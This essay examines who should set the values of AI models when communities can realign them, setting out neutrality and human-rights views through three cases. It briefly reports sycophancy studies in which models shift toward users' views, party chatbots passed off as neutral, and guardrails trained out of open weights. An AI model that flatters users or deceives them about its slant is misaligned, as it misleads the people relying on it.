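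Communities that dislike the result can change a model themselves for far less than it costs to train one. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts only a small part of a model. One common form, LoRA, stores the adjustment in a small separate file that people apply to the original model when they run it. The researcher Kush Varshney has proposed a library of such files, each holding one community's norms. Peter and Devlin imagine that a marginalised group could fine-tune the model that voices video game characters based on the group, license the resulting file to studios, and withdraw the licence if a storyline proved insulting.

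In *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, Peter (2025) compares the struggle over AI with the one over printing. As the press spread through sixteenth-century Europe, governments decided who could run one, and in England licensing led to a London guild holding a near-monopoly for almost two centuries. The comparison is a useful warning for anyone considering licensing realignment.

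Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have developed a theory that supports this view. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies work because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members never come to share the same goals. Trying to align everyone, or every AI, may therefore amount to one group imposing its values on others. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a quilt from many different patches. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree, and argue that if disagreement is permanent, communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI they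 use.

Their model for this is polycentric governance, an idea associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, in which many overlapping authorities share decisions. For AI, the authorities would include individual users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

This is a strong argument against leaving the values of AI to a few companies. It is a weaker one for free realignment, because under polycentric governance communities share authority with others, including regulators. Leibo and colleagues include coercion among the things that hold the quilt together. Their example is the federal enforcement of desegregation after the 1954 Supreme Court case Brown v. Board of Education, when the national government overrode local norms that subordinated a minority. Free realignment forbids exactly this kind of intervention. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that shared norms can stabilise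 bad behaviour.

Spreading power among groups can also concentrate it within them. Members of the congregation in Case A may get the opinions of a few elders instead of those of a Californian company. Gerard and Volkova's point about online forums applies here too, since a model trained on what a group's leaders allow people to say will mostly reflect the leaders' views.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit would go to communities. GPT-4chan, RightWingGPT, R1 1776, Arya and Enoch each came from one person or one company. Peter concedes that reaching a large audience requires costly infrastructure, and that the data used in a model's first stage of training continue to shape its answers. A freedom to realign would help a rich political party or media company more than a parish with a small budget.

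### The limits that these writers accept

Nearly everyone whose work supports the permissive view also restricts it.

| Writer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Kukathas | No aggression between groups; no right to have members who leave sent back |
| Gray, as Bacon describes him | A "universal minimum content of morality" that every legitimate settlement must respect |
| Norton | Education for everyone, other ways of making a living, and medical care for children whose parents refuse it |
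| Galston | Protection of life and of the development of basic capacities; a meaningful chance to leave |
| Leibo and colleagues | "Broader societal constraints", and safety guardrails that the original developer maintains |
| Peter and Devlin | Arguably no platform for communities that advocate violence; central oversight of AI that advises voters |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Values that at least do not preclude liberty and pluralism |

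Bacon argues that Gray's limit, a minimum binding on everyone, brings back the universal standard that Gray had criticised in other liberals. Gray also wants people to accept that value pluralism is true, which would require many religious communities to give up a central belief. The elders presumably think that God has settled how to rank obedience and work, so they would have to reject Gray's theory even though it protects them.

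Galston's condition about leaving is the most useful for judging a model because he spells out what it requires. People need to know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and be capable of living in some other way. An assistant that teaches obedience might meet that condition if it answers truthfully when a woman asks what other churches believe or where she could find work, but one trained to deny that she has alternatives would not. A test that only asked each model for its opinion of marriage would not reveal this difference.

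The limit that Leibo and colleagues propose is the hardest to apply. They don't say which societal constraints should bind communities, and their guardrails depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to train the guardrails out, and Peter notes that online communities quickly did this. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments with community values to use open-weight models.

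### The three cases

Of these writers only Kukathas comes close to unlimited freedom, so his theory gives the clearest verdicts.

In Case A, Kukathas would let the elders build their assistant and offer it to members without state interference. The woman may ignore its advice, and if she leaves, the congregation has no right to get her back. But Kukathas gives groups no special rights, so the elders cannot demand anyone's help, and a host may use its own freedom of association to refuse the model. Galston would probably reach the same result if women in the congregation had a meaningful chance to leave.

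The verdict on Case B is the same, but it has much less support. The forum may build and release its model, because mockery is not physical violence, and a host may refuse to store it. The minority can only answer back or persuade hosts and deployers to drop the model. Peter and Devlin's limit on groups that advocate violence would not apply either, since the model insults people without calling for attacks on them. Yet one of their main reasons for taking alignment away from large companies is that current models can demean marginalised groups, and the forum would be using the freedom they propose to train a model to do so on purpose.

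In Case C, the party may build a chatbot that favours it. The deception is harder to defend, because voters who believe they are consulting a neutral source have not chosen to associate with the party. But Kukathas's ban on aggression covers only violence against people and property, so on his theory the state still may not act, and exposing the chatbot is left to journalists and rival parties. Peter and Devlin disagree with him here, warning that if each party ran its own model to inform voters, even openly, the result could be echo chambers and polarisation. They want elections to use a single system with central oversight, which parties, citizens and independent monitors would design together.

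## The view that institutions should stay neutral

Peter and Devlin's proposal for a single election chatbot assumes that somebody could run it without favouring a party. Political philosophers have studied what this kind of restraint requires, mostly of governments. Liberal neutrality is the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another. Under this principle, a government may not ban the elders' assistant in Case A, or fund a feminist rival, on the grounds that marriages between equals are better. It may still act for other reasons, such as protecting members from violence, so the principle allows more intervention than Kukathas does.

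### Neutral aims and neutral effects

A policy has a neutral aim if the state did not adopt it to promote a way of life. It has a neutral effect if it makes no way of life easier or harder to follow than the others. A school system that teaches every girl mathematics may aim only to prepare children for work, but a sect will find it harder to persuade its daughters that they belong at home.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that a state cannot be neutral in its effects, because any fair constitution influences which beliefs gain followers and which die out. He asked only that the state not design its institutions to favour a particular religion or philosophy. Charles Larmore, another American philosopher, had taken a similar view in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), arguing that neutrality limits how a state may justify its decisions, whatever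 their results.

The same distinction applies to chatbots. If a general-purpose model accurately answers teenagers' questions about evolution or other religions, some congregations will probably lose members as a result. The developer is then not neutral in its effects, but it is neutral in its aims unless it wanted that result.

### Why the state should be neutral

Larmore starts from the fact that people who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about how to live. He adds a principle of equal respect. Forcing people to live by a rule that makes sense only if they accept someone else's idea of the good life treats them as objects, even though they can judge reasons for themselves. So when people disagree, they should look for a solution in the beliefs they still share. A state that does this will not base its laws on any one idea of the good life.

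Unlike Gray's argument, Larmore's doesn't depend on value pluralism. Someone who rejects pluralism can still accept that sincere people disagree, so the elders could accept Larmore's case for neutrality without giving up any of their beliefs.

Rawls explains that the disagreement lasts because the evidence on moral questions is complicated, people weigh it differently, and their experiences of life differ. Under free institutions, this produces a permanent variety of what he calls reasonable doctrines. For Rawls, a reasonable person offers others fair terms of cooperation, keeps to them if others do, and does not use state power to suppress beliefs that other reasonable people hold. Doctrines that reject these terms exist in every free society, and Rawls thought a just society had to restrain them so they could not overturn its institutions.

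Sorensen and colleagues can count an answer as "reasonable" because large parts of the population agree with it. For Rawls, a doctrine's popularity is irrelevant to whether it is reasonable, and a doctrine that denies a minority equal citizenship is unreasonable even if nine people in ten believe it.

The elders' teaching is harder to classify. A church can tell wives to obey their husbands and still accept that the law gives women the same rights as men. Rawls wrote in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that churches need not run themselves democratically, but that their members keep all their rights as citizens. On that view, the elders' doctrine is probably reasonable unless they ask the law to enforce it.

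### Whom the duty binds

The arguments for neutrality fit the state because it can use force, claims to act for everyone and is hard to leave. A church exists to promote a conception of the good life, and a political party exists to promote its own side, so neither violates a duty of neutrality by building a model that reflects its views.

It is disputed whether a company that serves a billion people has a duty to be neutral. Larmore's argument is about force, and a chatbot forces nobody to do anything. Users can also switch to another chatbot. A law requiring neutral answers would have officials decide which answers are neutral, as a US order on the models that federal agencies buy already does. One argument for such a duty is that a few general-purpose chatbots reach more people than any newspaper ever did. OpenAI expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, and gives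 this as a reason to limit its users' freedom as little as possible.

The argument for a duty to stay neutral seems to have some force for a company that offers one assistant to everyone and invites them all to rely on it. It seems to have little force for Gab, which tells customers that its assistant Arya is right-wing, or for a host that only stores other people's models.

### Altman's answer

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would be comfortable with an AI "as against gay marriage as most Africans are" (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). Altman replied that there was "a version of that", and that users should be allowed to have a problem with gay people. He said that if this was someone's considered belief, the AI should not tell them that they were "wrong or immoral or dumb", though it could suggest another way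 of thinking about it.

Carlson asked about the AI's position, but Altman mainly discussed the user's. A chatbot can follow Altman's rule without opposing gay marriage or agreeing with a user who opposes it.

Shortly before this, Altman had given a different standard, saying that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views, or for now those of its users. This standard isn't neutral, because if most users came to oppose gay marriage, the model would oppose it too, even when talking to gay users. Altman came closest to liberal neutrality later, when discussing assisted dying. He said that ChatGPT should not be for or against things, but added that he was thinking on the spot.

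### What developers have written down

OpenAI's written rules are more consistent. The company announced the current version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the company's red lines unchanged.

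The Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's adjustable rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, and then those from the user. Objectivity is a default that developers and users can change. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that they must change it explicitly so that the model's stance doesn't drift unnoticed. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, this is still true of the current version, and the model should not guess which viewpoint a user would like. OpenAI says it avoids training models to follow its own view of what is good for society because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality".

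In the examples in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model answers questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by giving laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. If someone asks whether slavery should be legal, it says plainly that slavery is wrong. It may describe an Afghan jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes, with respect for its local standing, while mentioning that some of its rulings have been criticised on human rights grounds. It will write a flatmate advertisement that excludes parents but not one that excludes white people, because a root rule forbids demeaning or discriminatory content about protected groups.

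OpenAI's limits resemble Rawls's, since equal standing is not open for debate and most other moral questions are. But many questions fall between the settled ones, like slavery, and the open ones, like the best diet. Whether a wife should obey her husband is one of these, and the model could fairly treat it as a religious question on which believers differ. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the 2026 version also adds a default on following relevant social norms. In a place where most people expect wives to obey, that default could conflict with objectivity.

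Developers can also customise a model to take a political side. In one of the 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It gives developers broad latitude to give such instructions, but warns that some kinds of intentional deception break its usage policies. In ChatGPT, OpenAI promises not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity.

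In January 2026 Anthropic published the current version of its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why. Anthropic compares Claude's role to a judge's, a mediator's or a civil servant's. By default Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its opinions on divisive ones to itself, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. A business that builds on Claude can adjust these defaults, but it may not turn Claude against the users it is talking to, for example by having it demean them or manipulate them against their own interests. The constitution's absolute prohibitions cover extreme cases such as weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children. Hate speech is not on that list, so Claude has to weigh the harm in context. Mowshowitz says the companies differ in whether they emphasize rules of action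 or character.

The elders might get different answers from the two companies. OpenAI would ask whether telling wives to obey demeans women, while Anthropic would ask whether the assistant works against the woman who is asking. But this matters only if the elders rent a model. They could instead retrain one of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for people to run and customise on their own equipment (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

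### Is a neutral model possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no developer can fully achieve neutrality. People disagree about what counts as neutral, so there is no agreed baseline. Bias also enters through the training data, developers' design choices and the way users phrase their questions. Even when a model presents both sides of an argument, someone has to decide which two sides to present.

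"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing to take part, laying out the reasonable views, or being open about a slant. Others apply to a whole system, and one applies to the whole market, where many models with different slants might balance one another. By that reasoning, community models could themselves serve neutrality, but the balance would help only people who know which slant their model has and sometimes consult another. A member of a congregation with one approved assistant would not benefit.

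The argument that neutrality is impossible is a stronger objection to companies' claims that their answers are neutral than to liberal neutrality itself. Rawls had already conceded that neutral effects were unattainable, and a developer can still avoid trying to push users towards a way of life. OpenAI also concedes part of the argument, describing decisions about what is helpful and safe as "inherently value-laden".

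*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model that approximates neutrality by following each user's leanings produces variety only on average. A conservative gets conservative answers and a socialist gets socialist ones, and neither meets any disagreement. Training on human feedback encourages this because the people who rate answers often prefer agreement. In a small test on contested questions of value, with samples of 198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to move towards the user's view without giving good reasons for the change. The paper recommends that models state the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a reason. Altman's rule is compatible with this, as long as the chatbot actually offers the other way of thinking about a question. A community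 model designed only to repeat its community's views does not meet this standard.

### What users think of neutral answers

Users seem to like answers that look neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers.

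On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second strongest, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

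The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. An Alibaba model's original answer about the death penalty had supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that the states remained divided. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the model that wrote them.

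This does not show that partisans prefer neutral answers to ones that share their views. Most of the original answers leaned left, so Republicans had little chance to make that comparison, and Harrison reports the result for all users together. The ratings also measure how answers look to people, not whether they are correct. Hall accepts that a neutral-sounding answer may be factually wrong and that a correct one may sound biased, and calls neutrality "not a panacea".

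Hall also sees some merit in companies offering separate models for different political views, because no company would then dictate values to everyone. But Hall worries that people would hear only what they already believe.

### People inside illiberal groups

Institutions that stay neutral between groups can be indifferent to the people inside them. If governments and the large AI companies take no position on authority in marriage, the only institution the woman in Case A hears from on the subject will be one that tells her to obey. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, raised this objection to Rawls in *Political Liberalism, Justice, and Gender* (1994). She argued that his category of reasonable doctrines seemed to include religions that teach the subordination of women, and that a girl raised in one may never learn to think of herself as an equal citizen. Hall makes a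 related point that neutral chatbots may reinforce the status quo.

A neutralist can reply that the state is neutral about the good life but not about rights. Rawls's state guarantees a woman's freedom to take a job even if her husband objects. Rawls also wanted the children of strict sects to learn their constitutional rights and know that leaving a religion is not a crime, so that they would not stay as adults only because they did not know they could leave.

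A neutral chatbot can help in the same way. It can tell the woman that in most countries she needs nobody's permission to work, and describe how other believers read the same scriptures, without saying that her church is wrong. Neutrality also protects minorities elsewhere. If institutions may correct the values of groups they disapprove of, then an institution in a country where most people oppose gay marriage may correct a congregation that performs gay weddings.

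The second half of this reply is strong, but the first half depends on the woman asking a neutral chatbot. If she asks the elders' assistant, she may never hear about her legal rights, and neutrality does not oblige the elders to mention them. A neutralist could insist that every community model state such facts accurately. But that would be a minimum standard for private groups, which Larmore's and Rawls's arguments for a neutral state do not establish.

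### The three cases under neutrality

In Case A, the state may not stop the elders from building or sharing their assistant on the ground that equal marriages are better. It may use schools to make sure girls in the congregation know their rights, even if the elders lose some followers as a result, because the aim is neutral. A host may refuse the assistant, but if it promises to serve every faith, it should treat the elders' model as it would one from a church that teaches equality.

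In Case B, the forum's claim that a minority is stupid and dishonest by nature denies that minority's members equal standing, so Rawls would not count it as a reasonable doctrine. Hosts and deployers that refuse the model violate no duty of neutrality, and OpenAI's root rule would require its models to refuse to write such answers. A government ban would need a further reason, such as harm to the people the model demeans. Rawls thought a state could suppress political speech only in a constitutional crisis, and a doctrine can be unreasonable without causing one.

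In Case C, the party has no duty to be neutral and may build a chatbot that argues for its positions. On most versions of this view, though, it may not pass the chatbot off as neutral. A party might want to do so because, as the study by Hall and colleagues suggests, people trust answers more when they seem neutral. The state can respond without taking sides by requiring every party, including the one in government, to label its chatbot.

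## The view that rights or facts set a floor

A floor is a minimum standard that no community model may fall below, whatever its community wants. Unlike liberal neutrality, it applies to private groups. The elders in Case A might be free to teach obedience through their assistant, but not to let it mislead a woman about her legal rights. Supporters of a floor mostly agree that communities may realign models as they like above it, but they disagree about what it should require. Some base it on human rights, which governments have already written into treaties, and others on standards that anyone can check against the facts.

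### What the human-rights instruments require

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage and article 23 gives everyone free choice of employment, so the woman in Case A could appeal to both. The elders could appeal to article 18, which protects the freedom to teach a religion. The Declaration is not a treaty, but governments later turned its contents into binding law.

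One result was the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which had 173 parties by April 2024. Article 19 protects expression through any medium, which presumably includes a chatbot. Article 20 limits that freedom by obliging states to prohibit by law any "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, complained in *General comment No. 11* (1983) that some states neither banned such advocacy nor made a proper effort to prevent it.

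Article 20 sets a high threshold. According to the *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a guide to the article, hatred means intense and irrational detestation of a group, advocacy requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and incitement requires an imminent risk to the group's members. A model has no intentions in the legal sense, so a court would have to look at the intentions of the people who built or released it. Article 20 also does not list sex as a ground, so contempt for women falls outside it.

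The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* (1979) has 189 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 16 gives husbands and wives the same right to choose a profession. Article 5 obliges states to change social and cultural patterns of conduct to eliminate practices based on stereotyped roles or the idea that either sex is inferior. Larmore's neutral state could not accept that duty, because it requires a government to take sides on how men and women should live. CEDAW, the committee that monitors the convention, extends the duty to stereotypes in religious institutions and "the digital space" in its general recommendation 41, according to a text published by the campaign group For Women Scotland. An AI assistant that a religious body trains to tell wives to obey seems to fall into both categories.

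All these duties fall on states, so a congregation or an online forum cannot breach the treaties. A state, however, may breach them by failing to act against such a group. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies, which would include hosts and AI developers, should respect human rights, but the principles are not law.

### What states refused to accept

A state can join a treaty but decline some of its duties by entering a reservation. Many states have entered reservations to the women's convention, and several of these closely match Case A. Malaysia and Jordan do not accept the provision on choosing a profession. Micronesia kept the right not to apply article 5 to marital customs that divide decision-making, as long as the conduct is private and voluntary. Niger argued that no act of authority could abolish such customs. India promised to apply article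 5 in keeping with its policy of not interfering in "the personal affairs of any Community" without that community's consent, a policy close to Kukathas's position. The United Kingdom excluded the affairs of religious denominations.

The convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with its purpose. *Reservations*, a guide by the women's rights organisation IWRAW-AP, explains that the rest are meant to be temporary. In practice, other governments can do little except object. Austria called the Maldives' reservation inadmissible and questioned Pakistan's commitment to the convention, but it still treated Pakistan as a party. The figure of 189 parties therefore overstates how much governments agree about authority in marriage.

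They do not fully agree about hate speech either. The CCPR Centre's *List of ICCPR reservations* counts 17 states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, with reservations or declarations on article 20 of the Covenant, which includes a duty to ban hateful advocacy. The United States wanted to protect its constitutional guarantee of free speech. Several of the best-known liberal democracies refuse this duty, whereas religious and postcolonial governments are prominent among those that refuse duties about marriage.

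### From treaties to AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought human rights into the debate about AI's values in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into powerful AI would amount to domination. He looks instead for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons.

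Gabriel gives three reasons for wanting global principles even if each society aligns its AI with its own consensus. First, some oppressive practices are popular, and controlling a territory does not give a government the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, groups with decent moral views still come into conflict with each other. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide into local versions, much as the internet kept its basic design wherever it spread. Open-weight models have weakened the third reason, because communities can now make local versions cheaply. They do not affect the point about popular oppression, which is the one that matters for community models.

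Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus. He cites scholars who find support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Some people value these rights because they believe life is sacred, and others because they see rights as a proven way to reduce harm. But he doubts that developers can simply apply them to machines, since they mainly govern how states treat individuals. He also sees a trade-off over which rights to include. Most people accept duties not to harm others, but these duties leave many questions open. Duties to provide goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have less support.

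*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) takes a more confident position. It treats human rights as a legitimate goal for AI that many cultures will use, and describes them as a "morality of the depths", which covers the most important claims and leaves the rest of ethics open. On this view, human rights set a floor because respecting them is necessary but not sufficient. The difficulty for community models is deciding whether equality in marriage is one of those most important claims.

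### Rights against the group

Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) separates two kinds of claim that groups make. External protections, such as land rights for an indigenous people or public services in a minority language, shield a group from decisions by the larger society. Internal restrictions limit the liberty of the group's own members, usually in the name of tradition. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions on members' basic civil and political liberties.

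A small community that retrains a model because the big companies' chatbots misrepresent it is seeking an external protection. The elders' assistant can serve the same purpose, and its advice alone does not restrict anyone. The assistant becomes part of an internal restriction if the elders punish members who ignore it or forbid them to use other chatbots. The forum model in Case B is neither an external protection nor an internal restriction, because its makers are not defending themselves against a larger society and the people they demean are outsiders. Kymlicka warned that a group can also use external protections to dominate others, as white South Africans did under apartheid.

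People can reject a restriction without forbidding it. Where a national minority governs itself, Kymlicka wanted outsiders to rely mostly on persuasion and support for reformers inside the group. He reserved force for extreme abuses such as slavery, mass torture or expulsion.

Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that Kymlicka's test misses much of what happens to women. A group can leave women's legal rights alone and still teach girls at home, where outsiders rarely notice, that they exist to serve men. Group rights can make matters worse by giving power to whoever speaks for the group, usually its older men. One of her examples is France in the 1980s, where the government quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives. Journalists who eventually interviewed the wives found that they considered polygamy barely tolerable even in their countries of origin, and worse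 in France. Okin wanted states to include women, especially younger ones, when negotiating with groups, because older women often have reasons to defend rules they have lived by.

The elders' assistant extends the private teaching that worried Okin, because it can answer a wife at home when she is deciding about a job. It also makes that teaching easier to examine, because anyone with access can ask it about wives and save the answer, whereas nobody can audit what fathers tell their daughters. Okin's remedy would apply too, since younger women in the congregation could help choose the sermons and rulings that the elders train it on.

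### Rawls's short list

Rawls proposed a much lower floor in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which asks how liberal societies should treat other societies. He described "decent" peoples, who are not liberal or democratic but do not attack their neighbours, consult the groups within their society before making decisions, and respect a short list of human rights. These are the right to life, including the means of subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought, personal property, and formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases alike. Rawls thought liberal governments should not use force or sanctions against a society that meets these conditions.

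The elders' assistant easily meets this minimum, since it doesn't enslave anyone or take anyone's property. The list does not mention equality in marriage, which is part of why non-liberal societies could accept it. But Rawls was not entirely consistent. In a footnote he counted articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration, which include article 16 on marriage, as human rights proper, subject to questions of interpretation.

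Rawls wrote the list for relations between whole societies. Members of a congregation in a liberal democracy can claim far more rights than it includes, because they keep their rights as citizens. For AI, the list would be most relevant to a company that offers one model worldwide and wants a minimum that a decent non-liberal government would accept.

### A floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

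In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue for a floor that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. They note that developers can now train an AI to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a party official in a one-party state or "a devout religious traditionalist", but argue that nobody should do so.

Some proponents of this view base their floor on constrained optimisation, which means getting as much as possible of one thing while staying within fixed limits. They want a model to be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. It may not give up even a little honesty to be more useful, and if no answer stays within the limits, it should refuse.

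Each part can be measured against something other than people's approval. Competence means solving the user's actual problem, so the test of a business plan is whether the business survives. Testers can check accuracy against outcomes, for instance with forecasting scores. An honest model does not give answers that are false or misleading according to its own internal probabilities, and testers can look for such answers by asking the same question in different ways and comparing how confident the answers are. Lawfulness means not helping people to fabricate evidence, pay bribes or evade the courts. Kazeev and Phan are concerned with whether authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally, and do not claim that every statute is just.

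A model may therefore draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to keep a patient taking it, even if the lie would help the patient.

Kazeev and Phan allow pluralism above this floor, and they sort cases into tiers. In the first tier, a model should adapt its language, manners and assumptions about holidays or diet to the user. On legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation, it may also adapt its advice, because no external benchmark makes either side correct. They allow no adaptation in the last tier, which covers values that violate the floor, such as treating bribery as acceptable where it is common or reproducing misogyny as often as a population expresses it.

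### What the surveys measure

Kazeev and Phan use surveys to show that a model that reflected public opinion would often be illiberal. They draw on UNICEF, the World Values Survey, the Arab Barometer, Transparency International and the European Commission's Eurobarometer, as well as legal counts by the campaign group End Corporal Punishment and by Victor Madrigal-Borloz, then a UN independent expert. The main figures, as they report them, are these.

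| Subject | Finding | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Corporal punishment | About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month | UNICEF, 2014 |
| Corporal punishment | About 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly | UNICEF, 2014 |
| Corporal punishment | Lawful in the home in more than 130 jurisdictions | End Corporal Punishment, 2024 |
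| Same-sex relations | Between 5% and 26% accept homosexuality, depending on the country, in the Middle East and North Africa | Arab Barometer, 2019 |
| Same-sex relations | Consensual sex is a crime in 67 countries | Madrigal-Borloz, 2023 |
| Bribery | Fewer than half of people in Iraq and in Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable | World Values Survey, 2017–2022 |
| Personal connections | 54% of people in Lebanon, 39% in Palestine and 25% in Jordan used them to get public services | Transparency International, 2019 |
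| Bribery and connections | 68% of people in the EU say these are often the easiest way to get certain public services | Eurobarometer, 2023 |

Only some of these figures measure values. The Iraqi and Lebanese answers about bribes are moral judgements, but the Eurobarometer figure measures what people think works. Someone who believes that connections get faster treatment may well resent it. Transparency International asked what people had done. UNICEF's figure for violent discipline includes shouting, insults and hitting, and it is far higher than the share of adults who believe in physical punishment. A model that learned from parents' stated beliefs would probably recommend hitting children much less often than one that learned from their behaviour.

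Kazeev and Phan also estimate that well over two billion adults live where most people reject homosexuality. They added up national populations, so the figure seems to include people who disagree with the majority in their country. The evidence is still enough to support their main argument that large numbers of people hold norms that deny others equal standing, and that a model that copied opinion country by country would reproduce those norms in many places.

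They add a reason not to do that even where a norm makes sense locally. If officials give jobs only to their relatives, it is rational to cultivate ties with relatives. But the more people do this, the longer the system lasts, and a fluent assistant that helped everyone do it would strengthen the system.

### Does the objective floor exclude the elders' assistant?

A floor of accuracy and competence rules out some illiberal norms. The claim that homosexuality is a disease is inaccurate. If parents want their child to do well, a model that tells them to beat the child gives incompetent advice, because the evidence shows that beating harms children.

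By Kazeev and Phan's test, the teaching that a wife should obey her husband looks like a legitimate trade-off, in the same tier as individualism and collectivism. The test is that no external benchmark settles the question and that a model can take either side while staying accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Answering the objection that their floor is Western, they write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. They plainly expect the floor to exclude misogyny and a traditionalist AI, but their definitions do not exclude either.

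Lawfulness does not help much, because a statute that required every wife to get her husband's permission to work could be predictable, and officials could apply it without favouritism. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that unjust statutes are a separate problem, but their discussion of it mostly concerns laws that force a model to make false statements.

The competence requirement has more effect. They measure competence by the user's goal, so if the woman wants to know how to support her children, advice to refuse the job is bad unless she has a better way to earn money. If she asks how to live as her church teaches, the elders' answer may be competent. An assistant that always replaced her goal with the congregation's would not be competent.

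Honesty also limits what the elders can do. The assistant could say that their church teaches obedience, but it could not claim that the law requires it or that all believers agree. It also could not hide her right to work, even for her own good, because Kazeev and Phan rule out well-meant deception. Honesty therefore gives her part of what neutrality could not require the elders to provide.

The women's convention would close the remaining gap. If a developer used article 16 as a standard for what a model may recommend, an assistant that advised that husbands should have a veto over their wives' jobs would fail to meet it, however honest the assistant was. This approach has four drawbacks.

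- The elders could preach obedience in person but could not put the same sermon into a chatbot, although their freedom to teach is also a human right.
- A rule based on stereotyped roles would probably reach much further than this case, to churches that ordain only men and perhaps to the conservative model that praises mothers who stay at home.
- The floor would lose much of its claim to rest on agreement, because marriage is one of the subjects on which many governments entered reservations.
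- Someone would have to judge which religious teachings about the sexes are acceptable, and Kukathas's worry about who controls such a power would return.

A narrower rights floor would let the assistant teach that God wants wives to obey, as long as it also told a wife accurately that the decision is legally hers. This protects her knowledge of her rights without requiring the elders to believe in equality. The narrower floor seems better for a private religious assistant, but it requires little more than the honesty constraint already does. The stricter standard is easier to defend for a model used by a school or a government office, because the state is then giving the advice.

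### Is any floor Western?

Critics object that every floor presents one culture's values as universal. Human rights owe a great deal to European and American liberalism, and Kazeev and Phan grant that they too are arguing from within a tradition. They reply that a standard should be judged by how it works, whatever its origin. Testers can check accuracy against reality without asking what a population prefers. This reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness, because societies differ on whether impersonal rules should come before loyalty to relatives. It also cannot justify including equality of the sexes in the floor, because Kazeev and Phan use the same argument to leave gender roles out.

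Defenders of human rights can instead point out that nearly every state has ratified the women's convention, and that the United States is among the few that have not. But it is governments that ratify treaties, and the surveys suggest that many of their citizens disagree with the contents. The evidence that Kazeev and Phan collect against copying public opinion is also evidence against Gabriel's hope of a global consensus, at least on sex and the family. Ratification still matters, because a government can hardly complain that outsiders invented a standard it accepted.

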